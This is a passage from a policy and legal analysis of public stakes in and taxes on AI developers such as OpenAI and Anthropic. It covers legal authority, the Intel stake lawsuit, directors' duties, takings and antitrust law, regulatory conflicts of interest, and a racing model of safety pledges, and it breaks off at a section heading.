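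Much of the disagreement among economists comes from different assumptions about where AI's profits will end up. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI can do almost all paid work. At first, people still consume most of what the economy produces, and a consumption tax is the best source of revenue. Later, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources themselves, so a government has to tax their capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. That is closer to Altman's 2021 plan for 2.5% a year than to a single transfer of 5%.

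Korinek and Lockwood's main model assumes constant tax rates and competitive markets, in which capital earns only a normal return. It therefore leaves out most of the rent that makes a stake in today's developers attractive, although they discuss rent separately. They place public wealth funds and windfall clauses before the first stage, as insurance against not knowing how AI will develop. They disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but write that the company had no input.

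Several politicians and executives would rather tax AI use. Developers measure and bill for their models' work in tokens, which are small units of text. The paper *Position* (2026) proposes a token tax that would add a percentage to the customer's bill. Cloud companies would calculate the tax, and the country where the customer used the model would receive it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use, according to Wossnig. That would be about $510 million on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

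Critics object that developers decide how to divide text into tokens, and that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year. Both are good objections to a fixed charge per token, but a tax set as a percentage of the bill largely avoids them. Critics also object that taxing American providers would help foreign ones, which is harder to answer unless the tax also covers foreign models. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers in the first stage to avoid taxing production, but this exemption would leave much of the developers' current revenue untaxed.

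Wossnig's simulation gives a less favourable result for countries that import AI. In those countries, corporate, robot and token taxes mostly miss foreign owners' profits, while a tax on local AI sales or on licence fees sent abroad reaches them. The token tax in *Position* seems close to that sales tax, so Wossnig and *Position* may disagree less than their labels suggest. For the United States, where many of the owners live, Wossnig recommends progressive and wealth taxes.

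The simulation's standard runs hold AI's excess profits at a constant share of national output. Wossnig thinks that share could double to a quarter, and a 5% stake would then entitle the public to about 1.25% of output. The simulation also values company shares at the cost of the underlying assets, but most of OpenAI's value comes from expected future profits. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to the effects of giving away shares like OpenAI's.

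The best time to start is also disputed. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy with manual workers, cognitive workers, machines and AI, and find that a government should begin taxing AI when cognitive workers start to consider moving to manual jobs. A public stake could be useful earlier, since its value would grow while the government waited.

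In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the same three economists compare policies for a world in which AI can do every essential task and remains under human control. They favour giving everyone capital, or a basic income paid for by taxes on capital. They assume that computing hardware and robots will be scarcer than AI software, and that the owners of this hardware will eventually receive nearly all income. If so, a fund with 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would receive little of that income, except through any data centres the developers had bought. Sanders's levy also covers chipmakers, data centres and robotics, so his fund would receive much more.

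## Legal authority and enforcement

A tax on AI companies needs an act of Congress. A voluntary stake like Altman's 5% would still require legal authority, both for an official to accept the shares and for OpenAI's directors to give them away. If the company expected a concession in return, it would also want a contract that a court would enforce.

### Accepting shares without Congress

A federal agency generally can't accept a gift unless a statute allows it, because private donors could otherwise pay for things that Congress had declined to fund. One existing statute lets the Treasury accept shares, but only if it sells them and uses the money to reduce the public debt, which rules out a permanent fund. Another lets the Commerce Department accept and hold property to help with its own work. That statute would suit Lutnick's plan for a government fund better, but paying dividends to every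 citizen is hard to describe as the department's work.

An agency that held the shares could not freely spend the income from them. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849, officials who receive money for the government must normally deposit it in the Treasury, and only Congress can then decide how to spend it. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025), this act and other fiscal law typically prevent agencies from even holding financial assets unless a statute allows it. Congress had passed such a statute before the government took stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008.

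The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency create or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Harrell (2025) notes in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* that Justice Department lawyers in the 1990s seem to have read the act as a possible bar even to minority stakes, though the one court that considered its scope was more lenient. A 5% stake would not make OpenAI a government agency, so the act is probably a bigger obstacle to the fund itself, because the executive branch could not set up a federal version of Alaska's fund corporation to hold the shares without a law authorising it.

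Harrell identifies one agency with a broad power to own shares, the International Development Finance Corporation. In 2018 Congress allowed it to buy "or otherwise acquire" minority stakes, wording that might cover shares a company hands over in a deal with another agency. But the corporation's purpose is economic development abroad, so it would be hard to justify holding OpenAI shares for American households.

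The Trump administration has made about 30 equity deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. The administration justifies them under the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (which funds chip manufacturing) and other supply-chain laws. In July 2026, Congress was considering whether to amend the Defense Production Act, which was due for renewal by 30 September, to explicitly allow equity stakes. Even that power would be better suited to taking a stake in a struggling supplier of military parts than to accepting a gift of shares meant to pay dividends to households.

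These gaps explain why the July reports said Altman's plan might need an act of Congress. Axios noted that the Intel stake came under the CHIPS Act and that no similar law covers AI developers. The Supreme Court also expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. A national wealth fund built on a statute for ordinary gifts would be an obvious target for a legal challenge. The administration might avoid the need for new legislation by putting listed shares into Trump Accounts, if the Treasury's rules for them survive in court.

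### The Intel lawsuit

A company that agrees to hand over shares is unlikely to sue, so courts may rarely decide these questions. Harrell suggested in August 2025 that a shareholder whose stake had shrunk might sue instead, and in March 2026 an Intel shareholder did. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues on Intel's behalf that no law allows the government to acquire stock in a listed company. He asks the court to declare the contract void and cancel the shares. He also argues that Intel received almost nothing for them, because the government paid with grants that Intel had already earned or had a right to receive.

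Drawing on court papers released in November, TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer admitted Intel's board could refuse the deal. But a summary prepared for the directors recorded his warning that rejection "will have consequences". The board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won improvements, including immediate payment of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the stake.

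Harrell thought the Intel deal probably complied with the letter of the CHIPS Act but not its spirit, because it released the company from some of its commitments to build factories. In 2022 the Senate considered but did not adopt an amendment that would have required equity from companies receiving grants. Those who argue that the deal was legal and those who argue that it wasn't can both cite this history, because the act neither mentions nor forbids equity.

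The Commerce Department moved the Intel case from Delaware's business court to a federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026), and a judge is due to hear it on 10 December (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026). If Paisner wins because no statute authorised the stake, the ruling would seriously threaten a similar deal with OpenAI. A government victory would do less to support such a deal, because it would probably depend on the wording of the CHIPS Act.

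### Directors' power to give shares away

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law allows companies to make donations for the public welfare. Directors must act in the company's interests, but under the business judgment rule, judges rarely overrule a decision by directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake in it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the benefit to the company can be intangible or uncertain, so goodwill may be enough to justify a gift.

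The size of the gift is a harder problem because Delaware courts ask whether a donation is reasonable. In 1969, one court used the tax deduction limit for corporate gifts as a guide, which was then 5% of a company's taxable income and is now 10%. A $62.5 billion gift from a company without large profits would fail any test of that kind. The board's best protection would be a vote by well-informed shareholders, since they would bear the cost.

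O'Keefe and his colleagues compare an early promise to stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, investors valued Facebook at $100 million, and later that year the company gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. When he used them in 2012 and 2013, he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options would look far too generous as pay if a court judged them by that gain, but they were reasonable when the board granted them.

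The comparison works for the Windfall Clause because a signatory will probably never owe anything. It gives little support to Altman's offer because the shares are already worth $62.5 billion, so OpenAI's directors could not claim to expect a low cost and would have to identify a benefit of comparable size. A written promise of lighter regulation would help them show such a benefit, but it would also turn the gift into a payment for a permit, which is harder for the government to defend.

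OpenAI's directors might face claims like those in Paisner's complaint. He accuses Intel's board of approving the deal without properly examining its legality, and of acting out of fear that Trump would attack them personally. He also objects that the government promised to vote with the board on most matters, a benefit other shareholders did not share. OpenAI could avoid that last objection by giving the public non-voting shares.

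OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. That supports sharing the company's wealth, though perhaps not only with Americans.

Delaware also restricts who can sue over that balance. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at OpenAI would be worth $25 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. OpenAI's directors would therefore be safer from this kind of suit if they made the gift before the company's planned listing.

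The non-profit foundation that appoints OpenAI's board owned about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the public 5%, the foundation's stake would fall to about 24.7%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the foundation as a charity, could ask why a charity for all of humanity should give up part of its wealth to a fund for one country. They would have more reason to ask if the foundation donated its own shares, because it would then bear the whole cost.

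### Shares as the price of a permit

The Supreme Court has limited what governments can demand in exchange for permits, mostly in cases about land. In *Nollan* (1987), a California agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency worried that the house would block the view of the sea from the road, but public access to the beach would not preserve that view. The Court ruled that a demand must address a problem the project would cause.

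*Dolan* (1994) added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the problem. A city had required a shop owner to give up land for flood control and a cycle path in order to expand, but had not shown that the path matched the extra traffic. In *Sheetz* (2024), a Californian had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a prefabricated home on his land. The Court ruled that the same limits apply to fees set by legislators, but left open how closely a standard fee must match each project.

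Suppose the government demanded 5% of OpenAI before allowing the release of a model that might help hackers. A fee for testing the model would address that risk, but using the stake to pay households dividends would not. If testing cost $50 million, the stake would be worth 1,250 times as much. The demand would fail both legal tests if they applied, but courts have mostly limited them to cases about land.

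*Horne* (2015) might give developers a stronger argument. Federal rules had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop if they wanted to sell the rest. The Court called this a taking of property and rejected the argument that permission to sell raisins was a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. It distinguished a 1984 case in which pesticide makers had to submit safety data, including trade secrets, before they could sell a dangerous product.

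Frontier models seem closer to pesticides than to raisins if they can help people attack computer systems. But the pesticide makers handed over information that officials needed to judge the danger, while officials would learn very little about a model's safety from owning shares in its developer. Developers might also argue that releasing a model is a form of speech. The government generally can't make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse them, but courts have not settled how far free speech protects AI models.

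A developer might be able to challenge a required contribution without making a constitutional argument. A 1952 law lets agencies charge for their services, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that these fees must reflect the value of the service to the person who pays. A higher charge may amount to a tax, which only Congress can impose.

The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which is one of the objections to the chip payments. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it depended on the cargo's value and not on the port services the exporter used. A percentage charge for permission to export a model would be vulnerable for the same reason, although it is uncertain whether software or an online service counts as an exported "article". A general tax on profits is lawful even if some of the profits come from exports.

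| Legal limit | Voluntary gift | Shares demanded for a permit | Compulsory levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | Needed to accept and hold the shares | Also needed to charge for the permit | Needed to impose the tax |
| Directors' duties | Apply in full | Apply, but refusing may cost the company more | Little room, since the company must pay |
| *Nollan*, *Dolan* and *Sheetz* | Do not apply | May apply, if courts extend them beyond land | Probably do not apply to a genuine tax |
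| Ban on export taxes | Does not apply | Applies to export permits | Applies only if the levy targets exports |

To decide which column applies, a court would look at how officials obtained the shares, even if they were called a gift. Evidence of a warning like the one in the Intel case would help a developer argue that it had no real choice.

### Objections to a compulsory levy

A president could not impose Sanders's levy alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no power to seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A statute would provide that authority, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property.

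Owners would argue that a 50% levy is a taking rather than a tax, because it gives the government votes and board seats in a particular business, with no option to pay in cash. *Horne*, in which growers had to hand over the crop itself, helps their argument.

Supporters usually reply that a tax is not a taking. In 1916 the Supreme Court left only a narrow exception for a measure so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. The company would create new shares for the fund, so existing shareholders would keep all of theirs, but that is a weak defense because they would still lose half the value of their investment. But Congress has taxed large incomes at more than 90% and large estates at 77%, so a high rate alone is unlikely to defeat the levy, and the transfer of control is a better objection.

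The bill may be more vulnerable to a different rule, which requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population. A tax on owning property is usually direct, and dividing a levy on a few companies this way would be unworkable. This is probably why Sanders's bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity, since the Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation in 1911. But that tax depended on a company's yearly income, while Sanders's would take half of a company's equity regardless of how much AI business it does above the threshold.

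Members of the commission that would hold the fund's votes are supposed to be safe from dismissal for political reasons. But *The Shareholder President*, a law review article about the Intel stake, called the main precedent for such protection "all but dead". Without that protection, a president could replace the commissioners and control half the votes in every covered company.

### Whether a concession binds later governments

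The leading case on broken regulatory promises is *Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the healthy banks could count "goodwill", an accounting entry for the failed banks' losses, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators closed some of the banks. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

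Courts won't read a government contract as giving up the power to make law unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Four justices in *Winstar* thought this rule did not apply, because the banks were asking for money and not for an exemption from the new law. A promise to OpenAI of "no new safety rules for ten years" would probably not stop Congress from passing some. A promise to compensate OpenAI if the rules changed would have a better chance in court.

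The official who makes the promise must have the authority to make it. The savings bank regulators could decide what counted as capital, but nobody in the White House can promise preemption of state law. When Intel announced its deal, it warned investors, in a passage Paisner quotes, that a branch of government might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". It added that only the Commerce Department had committed itself.

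Damages are also hard to prove, since a company has to show what the lost concession was worth. Many of the savings banks spent years in court and recovered little. A simpler remedy would be for a trustee to hold the shares, release a portion to the fund each year and return the rest if the concession ends. The contract could make an exception for new rules that respond to a serious danger.

A company would also want protection from paying twice. O'Keefe and his colleagues suggest that the Windfall Clause could excuse signatories if their taxes and donations together passed a reasonable limit. Sanders's bill contains no explicit credit for earlier gifts, but its wording may create one. The bill's Senate text requires a company to issue enough shares for the Treasury secretary to "hold 50 percent" after payment. If a company had 1,000 shares and the Treasury already held 50 of them, the company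 would owe 900 new shares and the original owners would keep 50% of it. If those 50 shares were instead in Trump Accounts or at the Commerce Department, the company would owe 1,000 new shares and the original owners would keep 47.5%.

### Joint pledges by rivals

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to give the public 5% of each company's existing equity does not set prices or limit output, so it would probably be lawful. A joint promise to contribute 5% of revenue is riskier, because it would make a shared price increase easier. The legal risk would be much greater if the companies also agreed to delay models or refused to deal with developers that had not signed.

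AI companies could safely lobby together for preemption, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust liability since 1961. But informal approval from the White House would not protect their other agreements. In 1940 the Court rejected that defence from oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices, even though the companies said federal officials had known and approved.

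Developers would face the least antitrust risk if the government offered each of them the same contract separately. If they needed to negotiate together, they could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements made under government supervision, but only for purposes related to national defence.

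### Avoiding the contribution

O'Keefe and his colleagues worried that signatories would get around the Windfall Clause through contract loopholes or clever accounting. They thought good drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this, but that the clause alone probably could not stop a company determined to break its promise.

The biggest gap in a one-time transfer of shares is that a company's leaders could move its business to a new company in which the public has no stake. Suppose OpenAI gave the public 5%, and its leaders later started another company, hired the research staff and bought the best models cheaply. The public would own 5% of a business with little future. A contract could prevent some of this by extending the stake to any company that takes over the models or is under the same control, and by requiring an independent valuation of large sales to insiders. It could not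 easily stop researchers from leaving and starting again with their own ideas, especially in California, where noncompete agreements are mostly unenforceable.

A contribution based on profits should be calculated from the whole group's audited accounts, so that the company could not reduce it by moving profits to a foreign subsidiary. The fund would also need its own right to audit the company. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, but that right can be weak. Paisner, an Intel shareholder, asked for the company's records in November 2025. Intel refused in December, then agreed to provide a limited set of board papers.

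Under Sanders's bill, the government would check companies' figures partly through their customers. A business that spent more than a set amount (about $32 million in 2026) on AI products or services in a year would have to report its purchases and the sellers' names to the government. These reports would help reveal a data centre company that hid its sales, but they would be less useful for checking a developer with millions of small subscribers.

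The bill's buyback rule may give the fund a larger stake than Sanders intended. If a company bought back 200 of its 1,000 shares, the Treasury would still count all 1,000 and require the company to issue 1,000 new ones. The fund would then own 1,000 of 1,800 shares, or 55.6%, although the same section sets its stake at 50%. The rule also has no starting date, so a company might have to count shares it bought back decades ago.

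### The 60% penalty

If a company underpaid Sanders's levy, it would face a penalty of still more shares. The bill recalculates the tax at 60%, subtracts what the company paid and adds the difference to the original tax. A company with 1,000 shares owes 1,000 new shares at the 50% rate and would owe 1,500 at 60%. The table follows the literal wording, assuming the company files a tax return and eventually pays everything it owes:

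| Shares paid on time | Penalty | Fund's final holding | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 1,000 of 2,000 | 50% |
| 999 | 501 | 1,501 of 2,501 | 60% |
| 900 | 600 | 1,600 of 2,600 | 61.5% |
| None | 1,500 | 2,500 of 3,500 | 71.4% |

The drafters may have meant the fund to end up with exactly 60% in every case. Either way, a company that fell one share short could lose control to the government, and the unclear buyback rule would make an honest mistake easy. The tax code's existing exception for reasonable mistakes would probably apply, because the bill puts the penalty in the same section as other penalties for inaccurate returns.

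A company that filed no return might face a much smaller penalty. The bill replaces the usual penalty for not filing, which can reach 25% of the tax, with a flat $1 million. Existing law also applies accuracy penalties only to taxpayers who file a return, so the 60% rule might not apply. OpenAI would still owe half its equity, worth $625 billion, and executives who deliberately evaded the tax could go to prison.

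### Moving abroad

American companies have sometimes avoided tax by merging with a smaller foreign company and making it the parent. Current law treats the new parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it because of the merger. Sanders's bill lowers this threshold to more than 50% for AI companies and adds a test based on American managers and business activity.

If OpenAI merged with an Irish company and OpenAI's old shareholders received 60% of the combined business, the parent would be foreign under current law. Under the bill, it would be American unless the group had substantial business in Ireland, which the regulations the bill relies on define as at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets and income.

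Collecting the shares could still be difficult. The bill requires companies to issue them regardless of their charters, but an Irish parent company issues shares under Irish law, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's taxes. The US government would have to put pressure on the group through its American assets and sales. The same problem would arise with companies that have always been foreign. The bill covers "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI receipts, so on a literal reading the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would also owe half its shares.

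### Withdrawing the concession

Withdrawing the concession is often a more practical remedy than suing for unpaid shares, especially if the concession is a licence. Federal law normally requires an agency to give the licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence, unless the violation was deliberate or the public is in danger. Protection under a preemption law is harder to withdraw from a single company, unless Congress limits it to companies that keep up their contributions.

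Some concessions can't be reversed. If a developer gets early permission to release a model and lets people download it, the government can't recover the copies even if the developer later breaks the agreement. For such a release, the fund should receive the shares beforehand, or a trustee should hold them until the developer has met its obligations.

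## How a public stake could change regulation and safety

If the US government owned part of OpenAI, any rule that lowered the company's value would also cost the government money. Senator Angus King of Maine called this a "built-in conflict of interest" (quoted in Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*).

### How the conflict would work

Suppose officials are considering a safety test that would delay OpenAI's models and reduce the company's value by 4%, or $50 billion. A public fund with a 5% stake would lose $2.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, its annual payments would fall by $125 million, or about 37 cents a person. With a 50% stake, the fund would lose $25 billion and each person would lose about $3.70 a year.

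These amounts are small, and preventing a serious accident would be worth far more. But officials would see the fund lose value within days and would never know which accidents the test had prevented. An official responsible for both the fund and the safety of AI models would have a reason to shorten the test or exempt existing models, even if OpenAI never asked for either.

In principle, the stake should make no difference, because a regulator who weighs all the costs already counts the whole $50 billion, whoever owns the shares. The bias arises if officials count the public's $2.5 billion twice, or care more about money they manage than about other people's.

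The conflict of interest would be greatest if the Commerce Department held the shares, because it also administers export controls and its secretary reportedly intervened over the release of GPT-5.6. The secretary would then be responsible for both the value of the stake and decisions that could change it by billions. If the shares went into Trump Accounts instead, the government would not own them, but millions of parents might blame politicians for a rule that reduced their children's savings.

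### Objections from senators and free-market critics

Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia was worried about government contracts, and told Chalfant that companies already suspected the Defense Department of favouring bidders in which it held a stake. A stake in OpenAI would give the government little direct financial reason to favour it. If OpenAI made a 20% profit on a $1 billion contract, a fund with 5% of the company would be entitled to at most $10 million, so the government would still save money by choosing any rival that bid more than 1% less. The greater danger is probably that procurement officers would assume their superiors wanted OpenAI to win.

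Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota feared that the government would tie itself to one or two companies and then find that another had a better product. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri disliked the idea of "big government owning Big Tech" and wanted to break up the companies, but was more open to a sovereign wealth fund.

David Sacks's main fear is political control. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his prediction that a government could use AI it controlled to rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour. To do this, a government would need control over what the models produce, which a non-voting 5% stake would not provide. His warning applies better to Sanders's bill, which would give a federal commission half the votes.

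Adam Thierer objects to passive stakes as well. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls them "soft" nationalisation and argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. He has some reason to expect that one stake would lead to others. The government started with Intel in August 2025 and had taken stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). She describes the stakes as attempts to gain control and says the government has no plan for selling the shares.

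### Public and private polluters

The best data on how governments regulate what they own come from environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. It uses records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, and records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act, each serving at least 10,000 people. Its statistical models control for differences such as facility size, past violations and local income.

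| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
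| Fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in air violations are only about one percentage point each. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air comparison to every kind of large polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. There is fairly strong evidence that public power plants, hospitals and water utilities commit more violations, but weaker evidence that regulators punish them more lightly.

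Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* reports that public bodies make up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant violation of the Clean Water Act. The figure is less informative than it sounds, because public bodies also run most of the country's large sewage plants.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation has little to do with profit. The manager of a city waterworks needs political support to raise prices and pay for better equipment. If the regulator fines the waterworks, local people pay, and closing it would leave them without water. Public managers are also more likely to have political allies who can get them an exemption. Only some of this would apply to an AI developer with a public shareholder:

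| Reason for more violations or lighter punishment | City waterworks | Developer with a 5% non-voting public stake | Developer with a 50% voting public stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public pays the fine | All of it | 5% of it | Half of it |
| Managers need political approval to spend money on safety | Usually | No | Sometimes, through the board |
| The regulator cannot realistically close it | Usually true | True if the government depends on its models | True if the government depends on its models |
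| Politicians defend it | Often | Possibly | Probably |

If OpenAI were fined $1 billion, a fund that owned 5% of the company would lose $50 million, but the Treasury would collect the full $1 billion. The public would come out well ahead, unlike the customers of a public water utility, who bear the cost of its fines. A small passive stake therefore resembles public ownership mainly in its political effects. The government could also become more dependent on a developer's models without holding any stake.

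### Companies that governments partly owned

Partly state-owned phone companies are a closer comparison. In the European Union, new phone companies have to pay the former national monopoly to connect calls to its network. The regulated charge was higher where the state still owned more of the former monopoly, which suggests that governments protected their investments at the expense of new competitors. The effect was weaker in countries whose regulators were more independent.

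Private owners also find ways to influence regulators. Bortolotti, Cambini and colleagues (*Capital Structure and Regulation*, 2010) studied listed European utilities and found that privately controlled ones with independent regulators tended to borrow more. Their heavier debts led to higher regulated prices, probably because regulators did not want a utility to go bankrupt. Keeping the government out of OpenAI's ownership would therefore not guarantee strict regulation.

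The US government faced the same accusation after it took about 61% of General Motors in 2009 to save the company. In 2010, while the US car safety regulator was pressing Toyota over recalls, the Cato Institute compared the government to a referee with its own horse in the race. In a Rasmussen survey reported in The Truth About Cars' *Poll*, 48% of Americans saw a conflict of interest, but only 25% thought officials were criticising Toyota to help GM.

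The accusation returned after a Chevrolet Volt, GM's new electric car, caught fire in June 2011 following a government crash test. The regulator did not tell the public until a reporter revealed the fire in November. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012), the Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, said the government still owned 26% of GM and had "tremendous incentives" to protect it. The senior Democrat, Dennis Kucinich, replied that nobody had found evidence of political influence. The regulator had just closed its investigation without finding an unreasonable risk. It should have disclosed the fire sooner, but the delay could have had several causes.

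GM's faulty ignition switches were far more dangerous, and GM's compensation fund later linked them to 124 deaths. The regulator decided against a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010. GM began its recall in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares. The 2007 decision came before the government owned any of GM, and official reviews blamed poor data and a lack of expertise, so the timing is weaker evidence of favoritism than it seems.

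Offshore oil provides stronger evidence of a conflict. Until 2010, one federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, collected royalties from drilling and enforced safety rules on the rigs. The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April of that year, and a presidential commission found that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. After the explosion, the government split the agency so that different offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. The oil companies were privately owned, so a share of the income was enough to create the conflict that King describes.

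### Ways to reduce the conflict

The 21% corporate tax already gives the government more than five times the claim on company profits that a 5% shareholder has, and the government still regulates the companies it taxes. But the tax applies to every company, while a public fund might hold shares in only one. If a rule moved customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, higher tax payments from Anthropic could make up for lower ones from OpenAI, but a fund with shares only in OpenAI would lose money. Share prices can also fall on the day officials propose a rule, long before it affects tax receipts.

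Under Altman's plan, the public would own 5% of every leading American developer through a fund, which would remove most of the financial reason to favour one over another. But a safety rule that reduced the value of a $12 trillion industry by 4% would cost the fund $24 billion, nearly ten times its loss if it owned shares only in OpenAI. The fund would gain from weak competition. If the developers all raised their prices, it would be entitled to 5% of the extra profit, while American customers would pay much of the increase.

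Separating the fund from the regulator is the most practical protection, and evidence from European phone companies suggests that it helps. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad. An American fund made up of shares in American AI developers could not do the same without selling them. Congress could at least give safety decisions to an agency not responsible for the fund, and require the agency and the fund to disclose any contact between them. But the president would still appoint the leaders of both and would want credit for the payments to households.

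Sanders would use the government's shares to block decisions that could harm Americans, according to Ma. The Nation (2026) argues that money is a fairly small part of the case for public stakes. Public directors could learn of a worrying test result before a model's release and push for a delay that week, while passing a new law might take years.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the proposed payment is actually yearly) argues that companies run against their own financial interests would be unlikely to stay profitable, so the fund would fail. That goes too far, since a company can delay a risky model and still make money. But every costly delay would lower the fund's value, so the commission would face the same conflict as a regulator. If the public directors approved a model that then caused a disaster, officials would also have to investigate a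 decision the government had helped make.

### Whether a pledge would slow the race

Sharing the rewards of AI could make developers more careful without any action by a regulator, as it does in the racing model that Bova and colleagues used to study the Windfall Clause. Each firm has a capability c, a number between 0 and μ that measures how fast it could build transformative AI if it ignored safety. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is

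c − s.

The firm with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. As before, enmity (e) measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, and w measures how bad it is to give away the pledged money. Both use a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the firms decide before they know who is ahead. If they pledge the whole prize, the winner and the losers benefit equally, so no firm gains by cutting safety and the model predicts no disaster. Each firm's payoff is then 1 − w. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, each firm's expected payoff without a pledge is about 0.58, so both gain from pledging everything if w is below 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous, the expected payoff without a pledge falls to about 0.33, and the limit on w rises to 0.67. The main result is that firms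 gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous.

The result holds only if every competitor joins, the firms like the causes well enough, and they trust the winner to pay. Altman's plan names only American developers, so it would fail the first condition if Chinese companies were serious competitors.

A 5% pledge is also too small to have much effect in this model. In the earlier example with a leader 0.3 ahead, it raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 37.5% to only about 39%, compared with 67.5% for a pledge of half the prize.

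Even that small benefit could disappear if regulators also loosened the rules in exchange for the pledge. Bova and colleagues did not include regulation in their model, but a legal minimum is easy to add. Suppose the law forbids any firm to choose a safety level below 0.3. A firm that is 0.3 behind a leader with a safety level of 0.6 could then overtake it only by breaking the law. The leader can therefore choose 0.6 without being overtaken, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 60% without any pledge.

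If the firms then pledged 5% in return for repeal of the minimum, the chance would fall from 60% to about 39%. They would have to pledge about 43% of the prize to get back to 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how trading the minimum for a modest contribution could make the race more dangerous overall. A concession that left the minimum in place, such as replacing several state standards with one strict federal standard, would not have this effect.

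### Smaller rivals and open-weight developers

A government with shares in the leading developers would have a reason to protect them from newcomers, as European governments seem to have done with their phone companies. It could do this with rules that appear fair. For example, a testing requirement that cost $20 million per model, probably written with the largest companies' help, would hardly matter to OpenAI but could stop a start-up.

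If a concession were limited to contributors, a start-up would have to give up some of its equity or compete under stricter rules than OpenAI. Universities and non-profit groups that train models could not contribute equity because they have no shares.

Under Sanders's bill, companies with no more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would keep all their equity, which would make it easier to attract investors. But the public directors on their larger rivals' boards would give them little protection. In the wording that Reason quotes, those directors must promote fair competition "among applicable AI companies", meaning companies large enough to owe the levy. A director could therefore support an exclusive deal that shut out a start-up without violating that duty.

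Open-weight developers let anyone download and run their models, which makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices. Customers benefit, but a fund that owned 5% of a $12 trillion industry would lose $60 billion if free models reduced the industry's value by 10%. There are serious safety reasons to restrict some open models, since their release can't be undone. But if the government restricted them while it owned shares in competing companies, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had acted for safety or for money.

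### People outside the United States

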